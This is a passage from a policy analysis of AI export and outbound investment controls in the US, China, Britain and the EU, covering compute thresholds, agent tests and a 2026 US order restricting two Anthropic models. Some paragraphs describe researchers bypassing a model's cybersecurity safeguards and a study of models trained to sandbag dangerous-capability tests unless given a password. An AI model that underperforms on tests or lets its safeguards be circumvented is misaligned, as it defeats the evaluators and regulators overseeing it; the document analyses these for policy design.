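In December 2025 Congress wrote the division between notifiable and prohibited deals into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The programme had previously rested on a 2023 executive order, which any later president could revoke. The Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three sectors already covered (chips, quantum technology and AI) and lets Treasury add others. Treasury has used that power to propose adding biotechnology, according to the press release reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the Act also covers countries other than China, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

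Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking public comments until 7 December. Congress gave it 450 days to issue regulations, a deadline that falls in March 2027, and Part 850 remains in force until the new rule replaces it. The biggest change for AI is a much wider ban. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) says Treasury would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The ban isn't confined to unusually capable systems, although the draft follows President Trump in calling AI "super intelligence". Wiseman and Tang report that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an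 administration that has mostly taken a relaxed approach to technology controls.

If the rules banned investment in every Chinese AI developer, the California fund would not have to estimate how much compute a start-up had used. It would have to decide whether the start-up "develops" AI at all, which is hard because so many software companies adapt models that others have built. A ban would also give Treasury less information. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the proposal signals that Washington is tracking where American capital goes. But under a ban, Treasury would receive few notifications about Chinese AI, because investors would either stay away or have a strong reason not to disclose their investments.

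A narrower ban would keep more of that information. Treasury could forbid investment in military and surveillance AI, as it does now, and require notification for everything else. But the proposal seems to assume that American money and contacts help Chinese AI companies of every kind, and more filings won't satisfy officials who believe this.

### China's interim registration duty

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, that they want to add to the country's export catalogue. The commerce ministry's announcement of the list (商务部, 2026) also requires exporters to register before they export anything on it, from that day until the revised catalogue comes into force.

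An exporter must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent, or if it licenses technology in China for use abroad. It must also register when the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity. This can cover a share sale in which no files move, so a purchase like Meta's would probably need registration if the target's listed technology were still in China. Finally, an exporter must register in any other case where the ministry requires it, by notice or otherwise. Companies can't plan around this last trigger because the ministry can add cases at any time.

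The online form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. A company can put several technologies on one form if it sends them to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise, it should file separately. Companies can easily supply these facts, and officials would learn from them who is getting the technology, but not how much difference it will make to the recipient.

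Companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. MOFCOM's spokesperson argued that this is workable because most entries on the list have specific technical thresholds, and invited companies with difficulties to consult the ministries. Self-assessment spares officials thousands of pointless filings, but the ministries are least likely to hear about the cases they would most like to review, where a company has persuaded itself that its technology falls just below a threshold.

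The duty also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. A laboratory that signed a licence in September and had delivered half of the code would have to register before handing over the rest, even though the duty didn't exist when it signed. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that the requirement applied immediately, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). If the ministries had announced a start date two months away, companies could have rushed their transfers through before it. But a short form with no waiting period is about the most a government can fairly impose on contracts already signed.

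Formally, the duty is a notification, since the announcement sets no period for officials to respond and no grounds for refusal. But public reports already make it look more like a licence. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, announced that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, translates the post as reporting that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports only that they had registered and had completed their open release and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registrations as "state approval". A foreign customer who reads these reports will reasonably ask the next Chinese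 supplier for its approval, which the announcement doesn't provide for.

Some companies seem to welcome this. According to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), the founder of one AI start-up complained that smaller companies used to have to guess where the legal limits lay, so they held back abroad. The founder saw the two registrations as a model for others. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, so it may not need a new filing for each release. Six days is also fast. But these are two of the country's best-known laboratories, and their success suited a government that wanted to calm the market, so it is unclear how an unknown company would fare.

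Registration is meant to be temporary. Once the final catalogue takes effect, exporters will need licences for the restricted technologies on it. MOFCOM plans automatic licences for open-source releases, Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and some other cases, which would let a company export almost as soon as it filed. In the meantime, the ministries can learn from the registrations what companies export, which is a good use of an interim rule. The benefit is limited because public comments on the list closed on 15 November, only a month after the first company could register.

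A government that grants licences automatically can later withdraw that easy route. The ministry withdrew easier routes in June 2026 under its separate rules for goods and technology with military uses, when it put 20 Japanese organisations on a watch list, according to the law firm CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit*. Exporters to those organisations can no longer use general licences or registration. They must apply for individual licences, with a risk assessment and a written undertaking about military use, and the usual time limit for a decision doesn't apply. One merit of this escalation is that it targets particular recipients and leaves other customers alone.

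### Europe's attempt to measure first

The European Commission wanted evidence before it chose an instrument. In January 2025 it recommended that member states review outbound deals going back to the start of 2021, including company purchases, joint ventures, venture capital and transfers of assets such as intellectual property. Governments were to send a progress report by July 2025 and a full report by the end of June 2026, so that the Commission could judge whether the risks justified further action.

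This is a sensible order of work, but the Commission asked governments for information that many of them had no legal power to collect. Each country could decide whether to require its investors to answer. A government that relied on voluntary answers would hear from cautious companies with good legal advice, but might not hear from investors with something to hide. The deadline for the full reports has passed, and still no EU law obliges investors to notify such deals. Even a country that only wants to measure outbound investment therefore needs a mandatory filing, though it could keep the form short and let the requirement expire after two or three years.

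### How encryption moved from licences to reports

Governments usually add controls more readily than they remove them. American encryption policy is a partial exception, because over about two decades the United States replaced most of its licence requirements with reporting requirements.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In the early 1990s the State Department licensed encryption software as a munition, and in 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possible keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by the weak version, using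 spare computers.

In 1996 President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products, which have 65,536 times as many possible keys as 40-bit ones, if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Foreign customers had reason to avoid products that the American government could unlock, and they had alternatives. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government was also losing in court, where the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that source code was speech and that he shouldn't need a licence to publish it.

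In January 2000 Commerce relented and let companies export encryption of any strength to most non-government customers after a single technical review of the product. Anyone who published source code only had to email officials the web address. In 2010 Commerce let companies classify most products themselves and report them once a year. In 2021 it dropped the report for most mass-market products and the email for published code that uses standard encryption methods, which suggests that officials were learning little from either.

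A company that makes an ordinary business product with encryption now decides which category the product belongs to and, if a report is still necessary, lists it in a spreadsheet by 1 February of the following year. For more sensitive items, such as large network equipment, unpublished source code and code-breaking tools, the company sends BIS a technical description and can generally export 30 days later unless officials put the request on hold. Some of these items still need a licence if the buyer is a foreign government outside a group of mostly allied countries, and exports to embargoed countries remain prohibited.

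The change clearly worked for companies. Its effect on intelligence agencies is harder to judge because their losses are secret, and police forces still complain about messages they can't read. The earlier restrictions did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak "export" keys of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

Reporting was good enough for several reasons. Strong encryption was already on sale abroad, so refusing a licence lost an American sale without depriving the buyer of much. Officials could examine a product once instead of examining thousands of sales. The National Security Agency still learned from the technical reviews what was about to reach the market. Encryption also protects American banks and companies, so its spread brought security benefits as well as risks.

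Models that anyone can download share most of these features. Once the weights are public, a licence requirement doesn't stop anyone from getting them, and China's plan to exempt technology already in the public domain follows the same reasoning as the American treatment of published encryption code. Ordinary AI products could also go through one review each, as MiniMax's registration of forthcoming models suggests. But a single review suits them less well than it suits encryption programs, because a developer can retrain a model a month later and give it abilities that no reviewer saw, whereas an encryption program keeps doing the same job.

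Unreleased weights and training methods for a leading model differ from most AI products because the buyer can't get an equivalent elsewhere. A mistaken approval could also help an attacker far more than it would help any defender. The closest counterpart in the encryption rules is unpublished source code. After 25 years of relaxation, the United States still generally requires exporters to submit that code for review and has 30 days to object. The encryption precedent therefore supports reports for most AI products, but not for the transfers that worry governments most. It is even less useful for the sale of a whole laboratory, which happens once and can't go through a product review.

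The precedent is perhaps most useful as a warning about timing. The 40-bit limit survived for years after students could break it, and it took lost sales, lawsuits and foreign competitors to remove it. MOFCOM has promised to take outdated technologies off its list as the field develops, but it has set no date or test for doing so. A legislator could write a test into the rule, so that an annual report replaces the licence requirement for a model once anyone can download another model that does the same things.

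## Defining which AI technology is covered

A filing duty, a licence requirement and a ban all need a definition of the technology they apply to. Legislators can define it with a number, such as an amount of training compute, or a phrase, such as "important information technology", one of the fields in China's investment review measures. Developers can check a numerical threshold before signing anything, but they can also design their technology to avoid it, and thresholds go out of date. A phrase can cover technologies nobody had thought of when officials wrote it, but it makes companies nervous about lawful deals.

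### Numbers and phrases

In law, a rule is a fixed test, such as a speed limit, and a standard is a phrase that officials interpret case by case, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while officials or judges decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to research situations in advance, including some that never arise. A standard takes more work to use, because each company needs a lawyer's opinion and each official has to think the question through again.

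Whether a precise rule or a vague standard takes less work overall depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose officials need 5,000 hours to write a precise definition of sensitive AI, and a vague one adds 100 hours of work for companies and officials on each deal. The precise definition saves time overall after 50 deals. By this reasoning, a government could leave the sale of leading laboratories to a standard, since such sales are rare and no two are alike. Software licences and joint research projects are far more common and mostly alike, so they need a rule.

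Kaplow also points out that a standard can become something like a rule once an authority has decided a case that others can rely on. Companies can rely on a decision only if they can read it, and China's investment review office took more than five years to disclose its first prohibition.

Vagueness also changes what companies do. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Richard Craswell and John Calfee (1986) showed that it can make people either too careful or not careful enough. Suppose a start-up can license all its code to a foreign customer for a profit of $10 million, or hold back the part that officials might object to and make $8 million. It thinks the full deal carries a 30% chance of a $20 million penalty, and the trimmed deal a 5% chance. It then expects to make $4 million from the full deal and $7 million from the trimmed one, so it holds the code back even if the full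 deal would have been lawful.

Now suppose officials seem so unpredictable that trimming the deal only cuts the risk from 30% to 28%. The start-up expects $4 million from the full deal and $2.4 million from the trimmed one, so it has no financial reason to trim. If the penalty is $40 million, it expects to lose money either way and signs nothing. A slightly vague phrase therefore tends to make companies too cautious, while a very vague one can lead them to act recklessly or sign no deals at all, depending on the penalty.

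Numerical limits have a different weakness: companies can design products to stay under them. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that had slower connections and nearly the same computing power. BIS then replaced its tests with ones based on a chip's raw computing power and its computing power relative to its physical size. Rhodium Group's *all in* credits BIS with agility for substantially reworking its thresholds within a year. Still, for most of that year, companies could lawfully sell chips that officials had meant to stop.

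### China's draft list

The 23 AI entries on China's draft export list of October 2026 use both numbers and phrases. *Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes several of the entries by item code, and 荣 sets out the conditions in more detail.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Ban | Type of data |
| Models offered as a service after training on China's "important data" | Licence | Type of data |
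| Core technology of large models | Licence | Any one of: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, a global top-ten rank |
| AI agents | Licence | Any one of: 20-step task chains, 60 agents working at once, 200 outside tools, each with minimum success rates |
| Agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban | Use, plus the agent thresholds |
| Malicious code generation by AI | Ban | Function |
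| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Licence | Function |
| AI chip design | Licence | Manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below, or advanced packaging |
| Technology for computing clusters | Licence | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |

The numbers may still change. Token Runner found no final version on MOFCOM's website on 28 October. In the previous large revision, MOFCOM published a draft at the end of 2022 and the final catalogue in December 2023, after narrowing some entries on new technologies in response to industry comments. There may be less to change this time, because MOFCOM says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft.

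A company negotiating a licence or a sale often needs to know whether the rules will cover its technology a year from now. For training compute, a developer can usually tell well before a training run whether the total will approach 10^26 operations, because it knows how many chips it will have, how fast they run and for how long. But it needs to know whether to count the computing power used for failed experiments, for generating artificial training data and for training the older model from which a new one starts. A company near the threshold could fall on either side of it depending on the answer.

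Probably few Chinese models now exceed 10^26 training operations. Most use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the model for each token, the word fragment a model processes at each step. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Step 5 Preview, a flagship model from the Chinese company StepFun, has 600 billion parameters but activates only 27 billion at a time, according to 宋 (2026), in *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%*. It would have to train on about 600 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Even a model with 50 billion active parameters would use only about 1.1×10^25 operations on that much text, a ninth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, adds to the total, sometimes considerably, but it would have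 to add a great deal to close that gap.

The parameter threshold affects more companies. 荣 lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as exceeding 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Developers choose a model's size before they train it, so this test is the easiest to predict and also the easiest to avoid. A laboratory can train a model with 1.9 trillion parameters for longer, and the result may well be more capable than a larger model with less training. Total parameters are also a poor measure of capability because a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of them idle at any moment.

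Developers cannot predict a year ahead how their models will rank. The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model is in the global top ten on "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export. One such evaluation is Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported in *AI大模型周榜* that Kimi K3 entered Arena's overall top ten in July 2026 and took first place in its separate ranking for front-end web development. In the week of 16–22 November, according to IT之家, Kimi K3 was 22nd overall and no Chinese model was in the top 20. Kimi K3 was no less capable than in July, but competitors had released new models, and versions of Google's Gemini 4 held the first three places.

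The differences in quality behind these ranks are tiny. Arena scores models on the Elo scale, where the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) and d is A's lead in points. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth in the November ranking, so voters would prefer the seventh-placed model about 50.3% of the time. Kimi K3 was 13 points behind tenth place, so voters would prefer the tenth-placed model to it about 52% of the time. A company's need for a licence could therefore depend on a difference that most users would never notice.

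Officials' choice of ranking also matters. 荣, writing in October, counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the global top ten. That is hard to reconcile with Arena's overall ranking a month later, but it may be true of another evaluation. A model could be first in web development and 22nd overall. The ranking test also misses unreleased models, because people can't vote on a model that isn't public. Unreleased weights are among the transfers that governments have most reason to review.

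A model needs a licence if it meets any one of the three tests, so the least predictable test makes the whole rule hard to plan around. A developer can keep a model below 10^26 operations and 2 trillion parameters and still find, on the day it delivers the weights, that the model's rank means it needs a licence. Officials could largely fix this by testing the rank when the parties sign the contract instead of when they export. They could also name the evaluations that count.

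The entries on data are hard for a developer to check. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, core data concern matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. Important data are a wider class whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A company that trains a model on hospital records supplied by a ministry can ask the ministry how it classifies them, but one that trains on trillions of words from the internet can't check every document. If officials later classify some of that material as important, the company can't easily remove its influence from the model's weights. Outsiders can't tell which current models these entries cover, because developers rarely publish their training data.

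China's internet regulator dealt with a similar problem in its March 2024 rules on sending data abroad. A company need not treat data as important for a security assessment unless officials have told it to or have publicly classified the data as important. This is a safe harbour, a stated set of facts that guarantees a transfer will not be reviewed or penalised. The export list could adopt the same safe harbour and judge the data's status as of the day training began. Even a defender of the list seems to have confused its data test. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher interviewed in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), described the list as banning "core" models and restricting "important" ones, although the list applies those words to data.

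As written, the agent thresholds are precise. A planning agent is restricted if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, divide up the work with at least 80% accuracy and succeed at each subtask at least 90% of the time. A system of cooperating agents is restricted if at least 60 can work at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and agree at least 85% of the time. A tool-using agent is restricted if it can handle at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90% of the time and succeed at the same rate when it combines three or more.

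These percentages depend almost entirely on the jobs in the test. An agent might succeed on 95% of subtasks when booking travel and 60% when repairing software, so two honest testers could disagree about whether it needs a licence. The threshold is also fairly low, since an agent could meet the planning test while failing about seven out of eight jobs. If a job has 20 subtasks and the agent succeeds at each 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job 0.9^20 of the time, or about 12%.

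荣 expects that the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu might need licences for transfers abroad. Manus might have needed one too. Its co-founder Yichao Ji wrote in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) that a typical task took about 50 tool calls, although a tool call is smaller than a subtask. A developer can know a year ahead how many tools or parallel agents it plans to support, but it can't know the success rates until it has built the agent and someone has specified a test.

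A second set of agent conditions covers only systems that can either plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least 10 agents at once, and that can also control at least 10 units, make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of humans on a standard strategy game. Game companies could be affected, even though the conditions sound like military command. 荣 notes that Chinese game companies' systems already beat 99% of players at *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II*. Those companies could keep selling their games abroad but might need a licence to transfer the decision-making engine.

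The two cyber entries raise a different problem, because they may not make clear whether general coding models are covered. MOFCOM says most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, which implies that some have none. Any strong coding model can find flaws in software and write harmful programs to some extent. If the ban on malicious code generation covered every model with that skill, it would cover the most capable general models, and the licence route for large models would be almost pointless. Officials presumably mean to ban only purpose-built tools, but a developer of a general coding model would still want written confirmation before promising the weights to a foreign partner.

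The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, according to the announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部). This exclusion is unusually easy to apply because anyone can check whether a file is available for download, and the company decides whether to publish it. According to 荣, it exempts DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. So of the three models 荣 lists above 2 trillion parameters, only ERNIE 5.0 clearly needs a licence for its weights.

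If Moonshot sold itself to a foreign company, the buyer would gain nothing new from Kimi K3's published weights but would learn a great deal from the unpublished methods behind them, and the exclusion doesn't clearly cover those methods. The exclusion may also make it easier for a laboratory that wants to supply one foreign customer to publish the model to everyone, since Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists new open-source releases among the cases that could get automatic licences. The ministry seems content with this incentive because it wants to encourage open-source development, but a government worried about misuse should not accept it.

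### American and British definitions

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule uses three compute thresholds. An American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. If a model is below these limits but above 10^23, the investor must notify Treasury. The limit is lower for biology because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Adjusting the limit for the type of training data is a sensible way to refine a crude measure.

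A training run of 10^23 operations now costs only about $140,000, assuming a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of full speed and rents for $2 an hour. A run that reaches the ban's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $14 million. Step 5 Preview would have used about 5×10^24 operations if StepFun trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Judged on compute alone, an American investor would then have to notify Treasury of a stake in the company but could still buy it. The model would also have used a twentieth of the compute that triggers China's test.

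Training compute is also harder for an investor to check than for a developer. If a Chinese company won't disclose it, an American fund has to estimate it from the model's size and a guess at the amount of training data. A fund that estimates too high could drop a lawful deal.

The US export control on model weights, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and China's draft now uses the same figure. Chinese officials had access to the American text. A research institute translated the framework that month, and MOFCOM hosts the translation, which expresses the hope that it will be useful to the relevant departments. The ministry may not have copied the number, since 10^26 is a convenient round figure, but the match suggests how a threshold can remain in use after regulators stop enforcing the rule it came from.

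The American control had a useful exclusion that the Chinese draft lacked. It did not cover any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, so its scope would have narrowed as open models improved, without anyone having to amend it. If China adopted the same exclusion, ERNIE 5.0 would probably no longer need a licence, because the openly available Kimi K3 was the highest-placed Chinese model in Arena's November ranking.

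Britain's 2021 regulations under the National Security and Investment Act define AI as technology that enables the programming or training of a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data by automated processing that approximates human cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. This definition covers much of modern software, so the regulations limit mandatory filing to companies that work on AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

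A founder can usually tell a year ahead whether the company does one of these things, but the purposes don't match the danger very well. A start-up whose cameras count parcels in a warehouse identifies and tracks objects, so a buyer may have to file. A laboratory that trains a powerful general-purpose model could argue that it has none of the three purposes, though ministers could still call in a sale. A notifiable deal completed without approval is legally void, so buyers have good reason to file whenever they are in doubt. In July 2025 the government consulted on redrafting the definition, partly to make it clearer that a company is not covered merely because it uses AI tools that others supply. That change would spare many ordinary companies, but the purposes would still be a poor match for the danger.

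### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations to train today would take C/6^t operations after t years. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 each year.

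| Years after officials set the threshold | Compute for the same ability, at sixfold a year | At 2.8-fold a year | Approximate chip rental, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 3.5×10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 1.3×10^25 | $4 million |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 4.4×10^24 | $600,000 |

The last column uses the same chip and rent as before and assumes that the chip doesn't improve and the rent doesn't fall, so it probably overstates the later costs. At the faster rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. A threshold that covered a dangerous ability when MOFCOM published its draft in October 2026 could miss a model with the same ability by October 2027, because that model could use a sixth of the compute.

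Whether officials should lower the threshold every year depends on what they are worried about. If they are worried about a fixed ability, such as breaking into a power grid, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. After two years it would cover any company with about $4 million to spend on chips, and most of those companies would be training models for harmless purposes. If officials are worried about losing a lead over another country, last year's ability matters less once the rival has it, so the threshold should track the best current models and might even rise. A single threshold can't serve both aims, but China's draft seems to combine them, since the ministry mentions both the risk of cyberattacks and the removal of outdated technologies from the list.

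### Keeping a definition current

Scheduled updates are the obvious remedy, but governments tend to be slow to make them. MOFCOM revised its technology catalogue for the fourth time in July 2025, about 19 months after the December 2023 revision, which had itself come more than three years after the one before. At a sixfold yearly gain, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about 17-fold in those 19 months. In the Global Times report, the trade scholar Cui Fan defends routine adjustment as a way to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. Routine adjustment would help, but companies can plan for it only if they know when it will happen, and the ministry has promised removals without giving a timetable. A law could require a review every six months and guarantee that a new threshold won't apply to contracts already signed.

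A threshold with an expiry date lapses unless officials renew it, so the government has to justify keeping the number. An expiry date would have forced an earlier decision on the 40-bit limit for encryption. But a useful control could lapse because a ministry is busy or a legislature is deadlocked. Officials may also renew the number every time without reviewing it, and the expiry date would then achieve little.

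A list of named models gives companies complete certainty, because a developer needs a licence only if its model is on the list. But models change too quickly for such a list to stay current. *国产大模型改写全球AI调用版图* (科技日报, 2026) includes DeepSeek V4 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 among the five most-used models on OpenRouter in early August 2026. 宋's figures show that by the week of 5–11 October, newer versions or different models had taken all five places. A list of the August models would have covered none of the October ones. A list of developers would stay current for longer, because new developers reach the frontier less often than new versions appear. It would also cover unreleased models, which officials may not know about. But a listed developer would need a licence even for trivial exports, unless the rule also set a threshold for the technology.

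Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about. For example, officials could ask whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, regardless of how much compute its developer used. A developer can't know the result until it has trained the model, but it can run the test before signing a sale, which is usually when it needs to know. The developer would need an agreed test with a set number of attempts. Otherwise, any percentage threshold would be as uncertain as those China set for agents.

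A seller also has a reason to want a low score. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password. A company selling such a model could pass the test and then give the buyer the password. Government testers could check for hidden skills by briefly training the model on similar problems, but they would need access to the weights and enough staff to do this for every applicant.

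These difficulties suggest that a government could promise not to review transfers abroad of any model below a low compute limit, and use capability tests to decide which models above it need a licence. The European Union's AI Act, which isn't an export control, takes a somewhat similar approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that its model doesn't. If a government combined a compute limit with tests in this way, a company affected by a badly set limit would usually face an unnecessary test rather than lose a deal.

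The duration of the promise would depend on the margin between the limit and the compute needed to train the first dangerous models. If those models take about 10^26 operations today and the limit is 10^24, efficiency has to improve a hundredfold before a dangerous model can be trained below the limit. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that takes ln(100)/ln(6) years, or a little over two and a half. A limit of 10^25 would be safe for only 15 months. The law could therefore set the lower limit, let it expire after two years, and guarantee that any contract signed before then keeps its exemption. Officials would have to count the compute used to train any earlier model the developer built on, because otherwise a company could train a powerful model for a few more days and count only those days. They would also need a separate, lower limit for biology, as Treasury has. A developer could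 still stay below the limit by distilling a larger model, unless the rule also counted the larger model's compute, which the developer may not know.

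## Defining which acts count as a transfer

A model can exceed every threshold on a control list without leaving its developer's servers, so legislators also have to define which acts need a licence. Sending the weights to a foreign company is clearly a transfer, but it is much harder to decide whether letting foreigners use the model over the internet counts as one. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies have relied for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power online isn't an export. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department departed from that understanding when it ordered Anthropic to keep two of its Claude models from foreigners.

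### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. It required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American permanent residents don't count as foreign under the export regulations, but most other non-citizens do. The order therefore covered a user in Paris, a French visitor in San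 Francisco and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could probably have blocked most connections from abroad fairly quickly, because an internet address shows roughly where a user is. But an address doesn't show citizenship, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nationality is even harder to check for business customers, because a developer often sees only a company's account and not the person using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees might use a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or autonomous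 agents that send requests to it. People could have evaded an order limited to users abroad by disguising their location, but such an order might have spared most American customers.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter. Anthropic could check users against a list of named organisations but couldn't check the nationality of the general public, which may explain why the model with fewer safeguards came back first. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after BIS evaluated the risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored general access to Fable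 5 the next day.

Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation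 of the risk of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tested could do the same. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

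The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether this bypass gave attackers anything new, because the company published a comparison and the government didn't. But the company was testing its own product, and its results don't rule out a worse bypass that nobody had found. Outsiders also can't check Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce to provide its technical evaluations and to say whether it had held other models to the same standard. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) set a deadline of 26 June for a reply.

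### Whether a reply is an export

Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited the Export Administration Regulations, which let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. His order applied far beyond those countries, covering a Canadian lawyer as much as a Chinese officer. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick also didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

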